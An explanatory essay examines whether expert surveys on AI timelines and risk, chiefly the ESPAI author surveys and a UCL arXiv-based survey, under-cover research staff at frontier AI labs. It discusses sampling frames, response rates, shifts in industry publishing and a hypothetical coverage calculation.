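# Do surveys of published AI researchers miss the staff of frontier labs?

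## How surveys choose which AI researchers to ask

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers collect opinions on when machines will match human abilities and how much harm advanced AI might do. The best-known surveys find respondents in the author lists of academic conferences and journals. But much of the work on the most capable AI systems happens at a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a person can work at one of these *frontier labs* for years without being named on a conference paper. A survey of published authors may therefore miss some of the people who know the newest systems best. How many it misses, and whether their answers would change the results, depends first on how the surveyors draw up their lists.

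Survey researchers have standard terms for the ways a list can go wrong. Suppose a town librarian wants to know what residents think of the library's opening hours, and writes to everyone who holds a library card. The residents are the *target population*, the group whose views she wants to describe. The card register is the *sampling frame*, the list from which she draws the people she writes to. Residents without a card are missing from the list, which is *undercoverage*. Some cardholders get the letter but don't reply, which is *nonresponse*.

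A reminder or a small reward may persuade a researcher who ignored the first invitation to a survey, but neither can reach someone who isn't on the survey's list. The people running the survey may not notice this gap, because they have no record of whom they missed. The gap distorts the results most when people are missing for a reason related to the survey's question. For example, a library that surveys only its cardholders about opening hours could miss residents who have no card because they work late and the library closes at five.

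The size of the group also matters. If 200 night-shift workers live in the town and 150 of them hold cards, their *coverage rate* is 75%. But on a register of 10,000 names, their *share of the frame* is only 1.5%, so they could barely change the average even if all 150 replied.

### Building a list from author names

An *author survey* is a survey whose sampling frame is a list of people who have published papers. The standard example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), at two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The team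 then searched for each author's email address, found one for most of them, and put the addresses in random order. The 2016 and 2022 frames included only NeurIPS and ICML authors.

The invitations went out in October 2023 to people who had published at the six venues in 2022, roughly ten to twenty-two months earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude among the events of the year before the survey. An engineer who spent 2022 building one of those systems and published nothing at the six venues that year was not on the invitation list.

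Much of the team's remaining effort went into dealing with nonresponse. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about AI danger would have no special reason to accept or refuse. To test whether payment raised the response rate, the team offered it to one random group of 1,003 authors but not to another group of the same size, and then offered $50 to everybody. The team also sent advance notice and repeated reminders, and about 15% of the authors with working addresses answered.

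According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts can estimate how common this kind of nonresponse is because the survey software records who opens the questions. Only around 15% of those who open them leave without answering any. There is no such record for people who were never invited.

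The survey software shows most questions to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of them, which keeps the survey short and lets the team compare different wordings. Because respondents are assigned to versions at random, a large difference in answers between two versions suggests an effect of the wording rather than of who answered. For questions about dates, half of the respondents are given probabilities and asked for years ("by when would you give this a 50% chance?"), while the other half are given years and asked for probabilities.

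Turning the answers into one date takes two steps. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to those three points. Call the curve for respondent *i* F<sub>i</sub>(t): the probability, in that person's view, that the milestone has arrived by year *t*. The aggregate forecast is the plain average over all *n* respondents:

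F(t) = [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)] / n

The headline year is the year when the aggregate probability, F(t), reaches 50%. If half of the respondents give a milestone a 90% chance of happening by 2047 and the other half give it 10%, the aggregate is 50% by 2047, even though no respondent gave that answer. Every respondent has the same weight, whether a doctoral student or a professor with ten thousand citations, so a group's influence on the aggregate is limited by its share of the respondents.

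### What the authors have answered

The most quoted question concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The aggregate dates for the first three rounds are as follows.

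| Round | Venues on the list | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and it moved by a year after small corrections to the code and data cleaning. The date hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in the following year. The list of venues tripled over that same year, but Grace and colleagues found that the added venues had no notable effect on opinion. The choice among publication venues therefore seems to matter little, though this check does not cover people who publish in none of them.

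The latest round, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. Its results appear in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 date from the 2023 round is still widely used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites it as its survey finding on timelines. The review calls 2047 a median estimate, but strictly it is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

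The same survey also asked about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 respondents who got this question gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better ought to be able to do every occupation too, yet the 2023 date for FAOL is 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to consider four particular jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work, or the actual adoption of machines, despite the instructions.

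The format of the question also moved the HLMI date. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, and those given fixed years put it 34 years away. These are large effects, and they came from random halves of the same pool of authors. The absence of lab staff may also shift the forecast, but a shift of five years, for example, would be smaller than the one caused by the question format. Still, respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so surveying a different mix of people could well give a different date.

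On extinction, AI Impacts used three wordings in 2023 and gave each to a different random group.

- The probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2%.
- The probability that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same: median 10%, mean 19.4%.
- The first question again, limited to the next 100 years: median 5%, mean 14.4%.

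Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet it drew the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Guesses also tend to fall on round numbers, so a modest difference between two groups can move the median from 5% to 10%. The result is best read as 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A separate question, which nearly everyone answered, asked how likely HLMI was to have an extremely bad long-run effect such as extinction. The median was again 5%, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

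### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London built their own list of AI researchers because, they write, there was no ready list to sample from. They used papers from arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The papers dated from January 2020 to February 2024 and came from four sections: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The 43,325 papers had 165,226 different authors, from whom the team drew 99,516 at random. In the summer of 2024, it sent each of them an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment.

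O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. They then dropped everyone who had not finished or had not ticked the consent box, leaving 4,260 responses, or about 4.3% of those invited. The fairest comparison with ESPAI counts finished questionnaires in both surveys, which gives roughly 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for ESPAI.

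This frame is wider than the ESPAI one. It covers four years of papers, where ESPAI 2023 covered one, and authors can be included without having a paper accepted anywhere. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because researchers in firms and the public sector use it. But the frame also defines AI researchers more loosely, since it includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology. Three quarters of the respondents said that their job mostly involved AI, and 32 people said that it did not involve AI at all. The frame is still limited to authors, so it misses lab employees whose work never leaves the company, just as a frame based on NeurIPS papers does.

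The questions differed even more than the lists did. The London team wanted to know what worries researchers, and whether the public debate and the priorities of technology companies reflect researchers' opinions. When they asked respondents to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. This can be consistent with the ESPAI medians, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

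Each team has criticised the other's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that requiring probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the AI Impacts methodology post, Grace criticises the London survey's low response rate and says the team selected the population themselves, in a way that is not transparent. Her point about selection seems weak because the 2026 paper names the arXiv sections and the dates. Her point about the response rate is stronger, particularly because the London team offered no payment and ESPAI did.

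### Why publication became the test

Surveyors must first decide who counts as an expert. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to learn what probability "the best experts" gave to high-level machine intelligence, and reported a median view of an even chance by around 2040 to 2050. The best experts are hard to identify because AI researchers, unlike doctors, are not licensed or listed on a register. A surveyor can pick names by reputation or post a link for colleagues to share, but either way the result may depend on whom the surveyor happens to know.

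Author lists avoid most of this. Conferences and journals publish them, so anyone can rebuild the sampling frame and check it. At the ESPAI venues, reviewers with no connection to the survey have already judged the work. In the AI Impacts post, Grace counts it as a strength that the team wrote to every author it could reach at a set of top venues instead of relying on "less transparent judgments of expertise". The point has some force for AI Impacts because critics associate the project with concern about existential risk. If Grace's team had picked its experts by hand, critics could easily have dismissed a median extinction risk of 5% as the opinion of her friends.

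A surveyor who knows the name of everyone on the list can also look up the people who did not reply and see whether they differ from those who did, as AI Impacts did in 2023 for a large number of them. The same venues produce new lists every year, so the surveyor can repeat the survey and compare results. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a similar approach in a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists whose names came from Web of Science, an index of academic papers. They also mention membership lists as an alternative, citing answers the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had from 475 of its members. Such lists leave out the many people who never join a society.

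A publication shows that a person has contributed to the open literature. This is a fairly low bar for expertise, since a junior co-author on a single paper qualifies, and the median respondent to ESPAI 2023 had worked in their area for five years. Publication also doesn't measure forecasting skill, which Grace and colleagues concede their respondents may lack despite being experts in AI research. Nor does it show what a person knows about systems that a company has not released.

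### Published authors or AI researchers?

Whether ESPAI misses anyone depends on whom it is supposed to represent. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as researchers who had published in top-tier AI venues, and call them "authors" in the paper's title, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues keep both the description and the title in the journal version. By that definition, a lab engineer with no recent paper is outside the target population, so leaving her out is not a coverage error.

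Few readers keep to that definition, and the surveyors do not always keep to it either. Grace headed her 2022 summary with a question about what "ML researchers" think, and the AI Impacts post discusses whether the findings represent "the broad researcher population". The 2026 review of forecasting methods refers simply to a survey of AI researchers. Research staff at frontier labs belong to that larger group, so if the list omits them, the result is undercoverage.

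How much it matters if surveys miss lab staff depends on how the answers are used. Grace runs the survey partly to test the old assurance that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and a few hundred worried authors are enough to refute that, whoever else is missing. The gap matters more for a date such as 2047, which is meant to summarize what informed people expect. It matters even more for ESPAI's questions about particular tasks. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if a lab with top-level resources would need under a year to build a system that does it, whether or not the lab would choose to. Published authors, most of whom have never worked at such a lab, therefore have to judge what its staff could do.

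## Why staff of frontier labs drop off conference author lists

Frontier labs recruit from the same conferences that supply the surveys' lists. After a lab hires a doctoral student who has presented a paper at NeurIPS or ICLR, her name may appear in print less often or not at all. She may write fewer papers, or work on training runs and code that nobody writes up. Her employer may also hold papers back, put them on its own website instead of sending them to a conference, or credit them to the company instead of to individual researchers. Economists have measured the drop in papers fairly well, but the evidence for the other explanations is mostly press reports, company documents and inference.

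### Publishing after a move to industry

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched people who had published academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records, which cover over 95% of private-sector jobs. They could then follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, even in years when a researcher published nothing. Much of the earlier work tracked researchers through their papers, so it lost people who left academia and stopped publishing, "exiting the data precisely when their trajectories become most interesting". Author surveys miss these people for the same reason.

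In 2001, 48% of these researchers worked in industry, and by 2019 the figure was 68%. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Dividing each group's share of papers by its share of researchers suggests that the average academic wrote about two and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start, and about four and a half times as many at the end. These ratios are rough because many papers have authors from both academia and industry.

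The gap could exist because people who care less about writing papers prefer company jobs. To account for this, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities, which controls for whatever is common to people who change jobs. They followed each person for three years before and after a move made between 2004 and 2018. By the third year, the researchers in industry were writing 64% fewer papers and obtaining 530% more patents than the comparison group would predict. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower.

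For a survey, the 30-point fall in the share of people publishing each year matters more than the 64% fall in papers. One paper is enough to put an author on the list, so a researcher who goes from six papers a year to two is still on it. The 30-point fall was about a third of the earlier level, which implies that about nine in ten of these people published each year before the move and six in ten afterwards. However, those papers could have appeared in any journal or conference, while ESPAI's 2023 list drew on only six venues. Someone with two papers a year is less likely to have one at those venues than someone with six.

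"Industry" in these data means any employer other than a university or college, including hospitals and banks. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied moves to six large technology companies, a group closer to the frontier labs. They linked the publications of 150,000 computer scientists to their self-reported job histories on a professional networking site. The share of new PhDs working at one of these companies three years after graduation rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020.

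| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 42,000 AI researchers in the US | 150,000 computer scientists worldwide |
| Destination | Any employer outside higher education | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft |
| Comparison group | People who moved between universities | People who took tenure-track jobs |
| Time after the move | 3 years | 5 years |
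| Papers per year | 64% fewer | 57% fewer (46% fewer in AI) |
| Chance of publishing | 30 points lower for any paper | 10 points lower for any paper that others cited |

The two estimates of lost papers are close, considering how different the data are. The estimates of how many people stop publishing altogether are further apart, which matters more for an author list because they bear most directly on who drops off it.

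Miserocchi and colleagues caution that their figures may exaggerate the fall in publishing after researchers join big companies, because those hoping for an offer may publish more than usual beforehand. On the other hand, the companies' hires had been increasing their output faster than researchers who stayed in academia. If they would have kept doing so, the true fall is larger than the estimate. The decline was greatest in core AI and computer vision. It was smallest in natural language processing, even though that field is nearest to today's chatbots, perhaps because most of the papers in the data predate large language models.

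Neither study provides much evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Meta trains frontier models, but most people at the six companies who once wrote a computer science paper do not work on such models. Extending the results to frontier labs is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a company competing on a single product that relies heavily on secrets has at least as much reason as Amazon or IBM to keep its work private.

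The researchers who move to industry are also the most important to include in a survey of experts. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records from the database OpenAlex, young and highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move.

### The list lags behind the job market

Young researchers often get company jobs because of a conference paper. Miserocchi and colleagues tested this with ICLR, one of the six ESPAI venues, which publishes both accepted and rejected papers with their referees' scores. Among 18,000 people who first submitted a paper there between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For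 students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year. The effect was mostly confined to men; women with an accepted paper were more likely to get a tenure-track post instead.

An ICLR paper therefore tends to put people on the list shortly before they take a job that may remove them from it. Because surveyors work from past papers, such a person still counts as an author for a while after joining a lab. Suppose a student had a paper at NeurIPS in late 2022 and joined a lab the following summer. She would have received an ESPAI invitation in October 2023 and could have drawn on a few months of inside experience in her answers. A colleague who joined the same lab in 2019 and last published in 2020 would not have been invited.

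The delay thus keeps some lab staff on the list, but it favors recent hires over those who have been at the lab longest. This follows from how the list is made, not from a count of respondents. Including more years of papers helps reach longer-serving staff. The London team used four years of papers, so an employee who published once in 2020 and never again could still get an invitation in 2024. But the email address on an old paper may be a university account that she no longer checks, so she would not see the invitation.

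### What the labs allow out

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a company restricting papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made publishing harder. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the purpose was to protect the company's competitive edge. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management held some papers for up to six months and stopped others entirely, and that one reason for restricting a paper was sensitive information about the Gemini models. The six-month embargo applied to content that the company considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

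In the same report, as quoted by Xataka On, a current researcher doubted that the company would release the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper under their own names in 2017, at the conference now called NeurIPS, and nearly all of today's language models build on it.

All three accounts go back to one newspaper investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence, though the investigation had seven sources. A six-month embargo moves a paper to a later conference, and perhaps into the next year's list, where its author reappears, while a ban removes her for good if she had no other paper that year. The 2023 ESPAI round drew on papers from 2022, so restrictions that began after that year cannot explain its results, though they would affect later rounds.

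PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Most of the original authors had changed jobs within the previous year. Google confirmed that employees had moved to Gemini projects and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others joined Isomorphic Labs, another Google company, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left altogether. This was a decision about research strategy and did not change the publication rules, but it could affect surveys in a similar way. A scientist who moves from AlphaFold to Gemini leaves a subject on which DeepMind published famous papers for one on which it reportedly restricts them.

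OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 NeurIPS paper with 31 named authors, all of whom would have been on an ESPAI-style list for that year. In March 2023 it described GPT-4 in a technical report that it released itself rather than through a conference. OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method out of the report, citing competition and safety. A person whose main work in those years was GPT-4 therefore got no conference paper from it.

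In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said that it generally does not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress, but that it does publish much of its safety research. Its interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, has published many of its best-known papers in its own online series rather than at conferences.

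Meta was for years the most open of the four. Its July 2023 paper on Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download, named more than sixty authors and described the training in considerable detail. But Meta posted the paper on arXiv rather than presenting it at an ESPAI venue. The paper could bring its authors into the London survey's frame, but they could enter the ESPAI frame only through other work.

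These documents show what the companies did with particular models, or said they would do. None of them sets rules for who may submit what to a conference. A lab can also tighten its internal review without announcing it. The DeepMind restrictions became public only because employees talked to a newspaper.

### Papers signed by a company

More recently, lab staff have also gone unlisted because a paper named no individual authors. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and the technical paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected when a blog post mentioned the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. He said that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that it was wrong to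 single out the people at the end of the process. The blog accepted his argument in this case but foresaw problems for authorship in general.

Bubeck's reasoning seems fair to the many employees who trained the model and would otherwise have received no credit, but it also leaves surveyors with no one to contact.

Naming the model as the author would not help the surveyor, and most publishers don't allow it. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the rule of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large organizer of computing conferences, that every author must be "an identifiable human being", which excludes companies as well as models. The Next Web reports that the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 also asks mathematicians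 to refuse authorship to AI systems.

Such rules might bring names back if a lab wants a journal's or conference's approval enough to list the staff involved. They might equally lead the lab to skip the venue, because a company that already has wide public attention can reach readers through its own website. A reader commenting on Silicon Reckoner pointed out that OpenAI had just put ten major mathematical results on its own website, and saw no reason to require human authors for them.

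The best-known cases of company signatures so far are in mathematics, and the ACM runs none of the six ESPAI venues, so the practice can hardly have affected the surveys to date. If AI systems come to do more of the labs' research, though, it could spread to machine learning papers. Then even employees whose work the company is willing to publish would be missing from author lists.

### Companies still publish a great deal

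Industry researchers still publish. Miserocchi and colleagues report that more than 45% of AI conference papers have at least one industry author. They also found that researchers who moved to the six companies published less overall but became more likely to write AI papers that ranked among the most cited 10%. Sifted, a news site covering European startups, cites figures from the search company Zeta Alpha showing that DeepMind alone produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, and that only Meta and the rest of Google had more influence. ESPAI took its 2023 list from that same year, so the list probably included many researchers from DeepMind, Google and Meta.

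*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) gives the most recent counts. It uses a language model to sort papers posted in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025 by their authors' employers. Papers written entirely by company employees rose from 729 to 2,594 a year, and papers with authors from both companies and universities rose from 2,528 to 7,441.

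The whole category grew from 12,520 papers to 44,832 in the same period, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the account of labs becoming more closed. Industry-only papers made up 5.8% of the total in both 2021 and 2025, while the share of mixed papers fell from 20% to 17%. These shares are uncertain because Maganur and Kejriwal could not identify the authors' employers for about a third of the papers. They checked 50 of these by hand for each year and used the results to estimate how the rest divided between the groups. By that estimate, academic, industry and mixed papers all grew about three and a half times, which means companies kept pace with the growth of the field on arXiv.

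That is evidence against a general retreat from publishing. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, because "industry" here includes companies of every size, and growth in papers from other companies could hide a fall at OpenAI or Anthropic. It also counts papers, so it doesn't show how many lab employees appear on author lists, which would require counting people. If a company's research staff and its papers both double, the fraction of staff who publish may stay the same, or a few prolific authors may be writing most of the papers while a growing number of their colleagues never publish.

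### Who stays visible inside a lab

Whether an employee appears on an author list depends a good deal on what she works on. Those who collaborate with universities have the best chance. In 2025 Maganur and Kejriwal found nearly three papers with both company and academic authors for every industry-only paper. Academics usually need publications for their careers, which gives their company partners a reason to see a paper through to a conference. But such partnerships were less common than one would expect if authors teamed up without regard to employer, so only some of the staff can publish this way.

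Some safety researchers also continue to appear on author lists. A lab that wants the public to trust its models has reason to publish research on their risks, and Anthropic's 2023 statement explicitly distinguishes this research from the work the company withholds. Scientists who apply AI to biology or physics were in a similar position, at least until the AlphaFold team broke up.

The staff least likely to appear on author lists work on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and on the computing infrastructure behind it. OpenAI said it left details of the architecture, hardware, data and training method out of the GPT-4 report, a list that closely matches what these staff work on. Much of their work would be hard to turn into a conference paper even without this secrecy. Keeping thousands of chips running for months, or finding out why a training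 run has gone wrong, takes great skill and may teach an engineer more about the pace of progress than a year of reading papers, but it may not produce a distinct new result to submit.

This ranking of teams is an inference from what the labs release. The labor-market studies cannot confirm it because, like the surveys, they include only people who have published. Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher only once she has written a paper, and the computer scientists in the other dataset all had at least one conference publication. An engineer who joined a lab straight from her degree and never published appears in neither dataset, so the measured fall in publishing covers only people who had published before.

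If the inference is right, the lab staff missing from author lists differ systematically from those who appear on them. A company has most reason to hold back a paper that reveals what an unreleased model can do or how to build one, and the people who could have written that paper know the most about the subjects of ESPAI's timing questions. Safety staff, who are easier to find on author lists, may know less about the next training run and have thought more about what could go wrong. The lab employees who do receive a survey may therefore be a poor guide to how the others would answer.

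## How many lab staff are listed, reached and counted

The coverage rate and the share of the frame, which the library example kept apart, can both be written as formulas for lab staff. If L is the number of research staff at frontier labs, ℓ the number of them on a survey's list, and N the total number of names on it, then:

coverage rate = ℓ / L

share of the frame = ℓ / N

People who complain that surveys leave out the labs could mean that the list includes too few of the labs' researchers (low coverage) or that lab researchers make up too little of the list (a low share). A low share may be fair if lab staff are a small part of the field. The share equals the coverage rate multiplied by L/N, where L is the number of lab researchers and N is the number of people on the list, so a list could include every lab researcher and still consist mostly of people at universities.

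Outsiders do not know L, and it depends on who counts as research staff. Including the engineers who keep the training hardware running would lower the coverage rate but hardly change lab staff's share of the frame, because few of these engineers publish.

Lab authors' share of a list can also fall while their number stays the same, because author lists are growing quickly. *Behind the Paper Explosion*, which tracks people who publish computer science papers on arXiv, has about 131,000 records for authors who first appeared in 2025, compared with an average of 43,000 a year from 2010 to 2024. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 accepted papers in the NeurIPS main track alone.

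### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, N was about 21,800. Grace and colleagues report how many people remained at each later stage.

| Stage | People | Percentage of names |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from the six venues | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 85% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% |
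| Reached the end | 2,650 | 12% |

The 15% response rate is the 2,778 people who answered divided by the 18,459 working addresses. By far the largest loss was the roughly 15,200 people with working addresses who never opened the survey.

Some of those who didn't respond may never have seen the invitation, since an abandoned university account that still accepts mail counts as a working address. The team took many of the addresses from papers, so this problem probably affects people who have recently changed jobs more than others. People who never saw the invitation look the same in the survey's records as people who read it and ignored it.

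In 2022, the ESPAI team shared its collected addresses with another survey, so it invited only a randomly chosen half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors. This further reduced the number of lab researchers invited, but they were no more likely to be left out than anyone else on the list.

### Industry researchers answered less often

To see who was missing from the 2023 answers, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. They looked up each person's gender, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia, making best guesses from public information. The largest difference was in employment. According to the preprint, industry researchers responded at 61% of the base rate, which implies a response rate of about 9% instead of 15%. Authors with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the base rate.

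The journal version words the industry result differently: people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. By that wording, their response rate was about 65% of the overall rate, since the overall rate includes the people who answered. The difference is small, and sampling error is probably a bigger concern. If a fifth of the non-respondents worked in industry, for example, a 95% confidence interval around the 61% would run from about 44% to 84%.

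A highly cited scientist at a company belongs to both groups that answered less often. If employer and citations affect the response rate independently, multiplying the two figures would make her 42% as likely to respond as the average author, but the published results do not show that they are independent. The reasons for the gap are also unknown. A $50 reward for a survey of about 16 minutes may matter less to people on company salaries, and some may have worried about what their employer would think.

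"Industry" here means any company, including banks, chipmakers and start-ups. Their staff may be more or less willing to answer than staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. AI Impacts has not published a response rate for lab staff, so the 61% is a stand-in.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose that frontier labs employ 2,000 researchers and that 500 of them were on the 2023 list. Both numbers are invented. The coverage rate is then 500 / 2,000, or 25%, and their share of the frame is 500 / 21,800, or 2.3%.

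If the team found working addresses for lab staff as often as for everyone else, it would have reached about 423 of the 500. If those people then responded at 61% of the overall rate, the number of answers would be:

500 × (18,459 / 21,800) × (2,778 / 18,459) × 0.61 ≈ 39

That is 1.4% of all respondents. The journal's wording of the industry gap would give 41.

Most respondents saw only some of the questions, so even fewer lab staff would have answered any one question. The last column below assumes that 1.4% of the answers to each question came from lab staff.

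| Question in ESPAI 2023 | All answers | Hypothetical lab answers |
|---|---|---|
| Date of HLMI | 1,714 | 24 |
| Date of FAOL | 774 | 11 |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 9 |
| Date of one particular task | about 250 | 3 or 4 |

A question version given to a quarter of the sample would therefore reach about ten lab employees, and the number could easily be five or fifteen by chance. The task questions have the fewest lab answers, although they concern what a lab with top-level resources could build within a year, where lab staff should have the most to add.

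Better coverage would raise these numbers, but lab staff would still be a small group. If all 2,000 researchers were on the list, they would make up 8.6% of the names, and about 155 would answer, or some 5% of respondents. That would be enough to report their views separately, whereas 39 people spread across dozens of questions are too few.

The example also shows why AI Impacts' check on nonresponse could not have measured the labs' response rate. With these numbers, the 369 responders would include about five lab employees and the 589 non-responders about fourteen.

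### Papers and affiliations are easier to count than people

Replacing the invented 500 with a real number would require counting the distinct lab researchers on the author lists. Such a count is hard to find, though several published figures come close. Google (2025) announced more than 175 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, which would be about 3% of the main track if all of them were in it. But the figure covers all of Google, not just DeepMind, and a paper by six academics and one Google employee counts as much as one by a large DeepMind team.

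Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* tallies affiliations, with 859 for Tsinghua University. This is closer to what a surveyor needs, but it can count a person once for every paper, and the most frequent author name at the conference appears on 25 papers. AI World avoids some of this repetition by counting each affiliation once per paper. Its totals still aren't headcounts, because ten DeepMind colleagues on one paper count once, and a professor with a second job at a lab counts for both employers. AI World notes that many leading authors now hold two posts in this way.

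*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers papers from 2014 onward, found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has recently fallen. It suggests that the industry work still appearing there may be close to academic research and done by people with academic backgrounds. On arXiv, however, the share of papers written entirely by company employees was the same in 2025 as in 2021. If companies are posting papers online without presenting them at conferences, ESPAI's list will miss more of their staff than the London team's arXiv list.

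Software that sorts authors by employer also makes too many mistakes to count a small group reliably. Maganur and Kejriwal had three language models classify 100 hand-checked records as academic, industry, mixed or unknown, and the models got 86% to 91% right. The researchers then added a second step to improve accuracy. An error rate of around 10% is tolerable for comparing universities with companies, but the errors could outnumber the members of a group that makes up 2% of the list.

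The best available evidence about who responded is a list in which Grace and colleagues thank hundreds of participants in the 2023 survey who agreed to be named. The list includes Iason Gabriel and Neel Nanda, both of Google DeepMind, so the survey did reach some lab staff. It doesn't give employers, but anyone could look them up and count the lab respondents. That count would be a minimum, because many participants are not named, and lab employees may have been more reluctant than professors to have their names printed.

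### Matching staff to author lists

Coverage could be measured by starting from the labs instead of the conferences. Some companies name the contributors to a new model in the report that describes it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for instance, credits people by name under headings such as pretraining and deployment. A researcher could use such a report in four steps:

1. Take the names of everyone credited with research or engineering work, leaving out those credited only for legal advice, communications and the like.
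2. Collect the author lists of the six ESPAI venues for the year in question. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses several public sources that would help, including the peer-review site OpenReview, the computer science bibliography DBLP and the conference proceedings published by PMLR.
3. Look for each contributor among the authors, using earlier papers, co-authors and past employers to tell apart people with the same name.
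4. Divide the number of contributors found by the number of contributors to get the coverage rate, and by the number of distinct authors to get their share of the frame.

This would also find people whom a count of affiliations misses. For example, a student who published in 2022 and joined a lab the next spring is on the conference list under her university, but her name is the same in both places.

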